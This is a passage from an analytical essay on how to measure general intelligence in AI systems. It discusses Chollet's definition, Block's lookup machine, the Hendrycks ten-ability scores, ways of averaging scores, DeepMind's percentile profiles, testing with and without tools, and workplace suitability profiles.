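François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, would reject the first step. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge, how much practice it had and how hard it is to generalise from that practice. Skill is only the product of this process. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Without such controls, a developer can produce high skill at any number of tasks by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training.

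Two systems could both get 90% of hidden-rule items right, one after five examples and the other after five thousand. A battery that records only the final score would give them the same result. The letter-row battery could partly avoid this by measuring intuition after 50, 100 and 300 practice rounds instead of only at the end.

ARC-AGI-3 applies Chollet's idea by counting actions, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of its levels. But this count leaves out what the model learned in training, which Chollet's definition says should be taken into account. A fair comparison is hard to design because people also start with inherited abilities. According to AGI Society, ARC Prize itself warns against treating a top score on the test as proof of AGI.

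*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) similarly object that learning is only one of many human abilities. They define intelligence as the maximum capacity to complete new tasks that examiners can score by objective, agreed criteria.

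Because the tasks have to be new, Gignac and Szodorai separate intelligence from achievement and expertise. Achievement is what someone has learned in a field through teaching or practice, and expertise is mastery after extensive practice. They cite two students who could repeat 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice, compared with about seven for most adults. In another study, training people to remember digits did not even help them remember letters.

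Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems had mostly shown achievement and expertise. The evidence has changed since then. Nobody had proved VP ≠ VNP before November 2026, so a model could not have learned the proof from its training data, though it had surely learned many of the techniques. Novelty comes in degrees, and outsiders can't judge the degree well when a developer keeps its training data secret.

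Taken literally, this definition also excludes much of what the battery covers. There is no agreed right answer when raters mark stories and jokes by taste. Expert intuition, as Kahneman and Klein describe it, comes from long practice with feedback, so it counts as expertise. Someone who accepts the definition could still find all four scores informative, but would not call them all measures of intelligence.

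Gignac and Szodorai describe AGI as the shared variance in the performance of AI systems, by analogy with the general factor, g, in people. They report the psychologist Arthur Jensen's view that nobody can find g by studying one person, because it consists of differences between people. The same applies to a single AI system. If every system got full marks on every test, there would be no variance and so no general factor, even though the systems would be as capable as the tests could show. Shared variance helps to explain why scores rise together, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular system is generally intelligent.

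In a study that Gignac and Szodorai cite, 101 people took nine cognitive tests on 100 occasions over six months. When a person's working memory was better than usual, their memory for events tended to be better too, though the abilities were less closely linked within one person over time than across people. Examiners could look for similar links within one AI model by testing it at many reasoning-effort settings and seeing which scores move together.

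People who want to avoid these disputes can claim only that the system matches adults on four kinds of task. This claim requires no theory of intelligence, but it still depends on what the tests measure.

### Compensation

A system can score high on a test of one capacity by using another. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Their main example is a model that cannot store new long-term memories but can hold a very long text in its working memory. Users supply a whole codebase or months of notes each time, and the model appears to remember them. Another example is a model that recalls facts unreliably and searches a database instead.

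The four capacities can also substitute for one another. A model with poor intuition about a new board game can reach a judgement by reasoning from the rules, and a model with poor logic can recognise a type of syllogism it has seen before.

Compensating for a weak capacity can be harmless, as when people with a bad memory for appointments keep a diary. It becomes a problem when the substitute stops working. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long texts are an inefficient replacement for memory and fail on tasks that take days or weeks. An examiner can try to find where the substitute fails by making the task longer until the text no longer fits in the system's context window, or by taking the database away. If the score holds up, the workaround probably didn't produce it.

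### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block raised a deeper objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line. It would pass any test of conversation within that length just by looking up replies. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

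Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. Even if only one in 10^300 were sensible, the machine would have to store 10^170 texts, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A real system that answers many unpredictable questions well must work out at least some of the answers from something more compact than a list.

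But a partial list of stored answers is possible, and contamination creates one. Block's objection is therefore a good practical reason to use private items and newly drawn rules. The objection still holds in principle, because many different processes could produce the same answers even to new questions.

The usual reply, which Burnell and colleagues adopt in their framework, is that general intelligence is a matter of what a system can do. Da Pelo and colleagues use the example of an aeroplane, which flies by mechanisms entirely different from a bird's, to argue that such machines cannot explain how their natural counterparts work. Their argument is compatible with saying that the aeroplane really flies.

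This reply is sometimes called functionalist, but functionalism in philosophy is more demanding. Da Pelo and colleagues trace the theory to Hilary Putnam, who identified a mental state by its relations to other mental states as well as to inputs and outputs. Block's machine has hardly any states between receiving a remark and answering it, so it would fail Putnam's standard too.

How much the objection matters depends on the capacity. It hardly matters for claims about logical results, because a proof's validity does not depend on the process that produced it. It matters somewhat for creativity, because a copied idea is not an invention. It is decisive for intuition, because a battery can show that a system's quick judgements are good but not whether they are intuitive.

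### What the four capacities leave out

Each part of the letter-row battery fits into one session, so a system could do well on all four and still forget everything by the next day. Learning and memory are separate faculties in DeepMind's taxonomy, and the battery tests neither. Burnell and colleagues count remembering to carry out a plan at the right moment, such as buying milk on reaching the shop, as part of memory. An assistant without this ability would be unreliable however well it reasoned.

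The battery also leaves out metacognition. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes SimpleQA, a test of very specific factual questions on which a model does well only if it recognises when it should decline to answer. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions, while Anthropic's models of the time did so far less often. A logic test that supplies its premises would not reveal this difference.

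Hendrycks and colleagues score general intelligence out of 100 points. The four capacities fall mostly under on-the-spot reasoning, which counts for 10 points, and fluency in producing ideas, which counts for 6. Those 16 points also cover planning and understanding other people's beliefs. By this scheme, a battery for the four capacities tests less than a fifth of general intelligence.

Separate tests also cannot show whether the parts work together. Jev, the small decision model, was good at predicting an opponent's move (90%) and at replying to a known one (98%). If these steps were independent, it should have got about 88% right in games that needed both, but it got 33% when it had to do both in a single request.

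The same comparison would work for the letter rows. An examiner could add items that require finding the hidden rule and then deducing whether a row can end as T under that rule. If a system gets 90% on each skill separately, it should get roughly 81% on the combined items. A score of 50% would suggest trouble combining the skills, unless the combined items are also harder to read or remember.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

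Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. These are their scores for two models, with 10 points available for each ability:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
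| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point rise came from vision and hearing, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. That is real progress in breadth, but it differs in kind from the 7 points gained in reasoning, and the total score combines the two.

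Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are a choice. For example, avoiding false memories is worth 4 points, the same as transcribing speech. The scheme specifies kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so that examiners can use the best tests available at the time. This makes the scheme harder to train for, but two examiners could reach different totals for the same model.

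In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published totals do not describe current systems. In 2025, Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but thought memory storage would need a breakthrough. In a later note on their article, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

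### The same scores under different averages

A single total requires a rule for combining scores. Suppose system A scores 95, 95, 95 and 10 on the four parts of a battery, and system B scores 60 on every part:

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 74 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 54 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 30 | 60 |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 |

System A is well ahead if the examiner adds up the scores and divides by four. It falls behind if the examiner multiplies them and takes the fourth root, and it does worse still under the other two rules. All four belong to one family, the generalised means:

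M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how much a high score can make up for a low one. A p of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and a p of −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p approaches −∞, it approaches the lowest score.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies this family of means to the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, using a slightly different total of 58 for GPT-5. GPT-5's result falls from 58 with the arithmetic mean to 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. The paper proposes averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

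GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 is less meaningful than it looks because it depends heavily on one score. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of one millionth. With a floor of one thousandth, the same scores would give about 31. Fourati also considers an imaginary successor that differs only in scoring 30 for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

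Fourati supports the new measure by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to its 24 than to its 58. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. The best models now score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but this does not mean they are 95% of the way to general intelligence.

Strict rules that judge a system by its lowest score also have a statistical problem. Suppose a system is equally good at ten things and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, its lowest score will be about 8 points below its true level. The lowest score also depends on which test happens to be hardest.

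No rule is right for every purpose. System A is valuable despite its weakness if a team can give each job to whichever system does it best, but if one system has to do everything alone, the score of 10 may determine the outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90 in total but zero for memory storage, and say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total.

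### Profiles without a total

DeepMind's protocol does not include a total score. For each of the ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would report the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms, with a margin of error. Independent examiners would check the tasks and the results. The framework illustrates such profiles with three invented systems and scores no real ones, partly because good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

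Percentiles make the scores easier to compare. A score of 60% may be excellent on a hard reasoning test and poor on an easy perception test, but beating 60% of people means the same on both. However, percentiles can't distinguish a system slightly better than everyone in the sample from one that is vastly better.

Burnell and colleagues count a score below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness, but most people have at least one such score. Gignac and Szodorai put the average correlation between human cognitive abilities at 0.45 to 0.50. If scores on the ten faculties are normally distributed and every pair correlates at 0.50, only one person in eleven scores above the median on all ten.

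A system that fails this standard may therefore be as general as a typical adult. How weak a capacity is matters more than whether it falls below the median. Someone at the 45th percentile for memory can live and work normally, while a system that outperforms nobody may be unable to do anything that depends on memory. Both would fail a pass mark set at the median, but their score profiles would show the difference.

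At the other extreme, a system could outperform 99% of the people sampled on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues say even this result would need further scrutiny, since no sample of tasks covers everything people can do.

### Models and systems with tools

Language models now usually work with tools, instructions and other software, so an examiner has to decide whether to test the model alone or the whole system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a score for the model alone would not describe what people use. They admit that this makes a model seem to become more intelligent when someone improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

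The difference can be large, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 show. A claim about one system can also rest on work done by another. Around the time of the AGI announcements, OpenAI presented a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof, while Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but not that Astra could have found it.

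The same system has to take every part of a battery. Otherwise, a developer could report a logic score from a version with a theorem prover and an intuition score from a version with reasoning turned off, and the profile would describe a system that nobody can use. Running the whole battery with and without tools would show which abilities depend on them. People in the comparison sample should have the same tools, so they would also need to be tested twice.

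### Whether profiles predict success at work

Employers would have a practical reason to trust a profile if it predicted which jobs a system can do. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares having such a profile to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres. A coach can predict the next jump better from that than from knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past attempts at unknown heights.

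Prunty and colleagues had two language models rate how much some 19,500 existing test items demand of each of 18 capabilities. They then used six AI systems' right and wrong answers to estimate how demanding an item each system could handle. They dropped attention and the memory for planned actions because the two models did not agree in their ratings of them. Task impurity remained a problem even with thousands of items, because difficult items tended to demand many capabilities at once. They therefore merged the remaining 16 capabilities into eight.

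In a survey of what jobs require, 410 employees chose the five most important activities in their work. For each activity, they designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. A system's suitability score for each activity is a weighted geometric mean of its capabilities.

The prediction depends on how strengths and weaknesses combine. Suppose a task needs two capabilities, and a system exceeds the demand on one by 2 units and falls short on the other by 2. With a neutral baseline, the model that Prunty and colleagues used for test items gives these chances of success:

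| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Strengths fully compensate | 50% |
| The setting they chose | 21% |
| The weakest capability decides | 12% |

Prunty and colleagues chose their setting because it worked best on 20 simulated systems whose true capabilities they knew. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis, so it shows only that the method can recover a system's capability profile if those assumptions are true. They leave it to future work to test whether performance on real tasks follows those assumptions.

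The results also suggest that profiles may add less information than one would hope. The six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, with knowledge and language near the top and reasoning about objects near the bottom. For nearly every activity, employees gave the most weight to much the same capabilities, including planning, language and several kinds of memory. When systems have similarly shaped profiles and jobs have similar requirements, a single overall score will often rank the systems in the same order as matching their profiles to the jobs would.

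Prunty and colleagues present suitability as a way to choose what to try first. It is not a probability of success and does not replace a trial on the job. To test its value, researchers would have to give several systems the same real work and check whether the systems' profiles predict the results better than their overall scores do.
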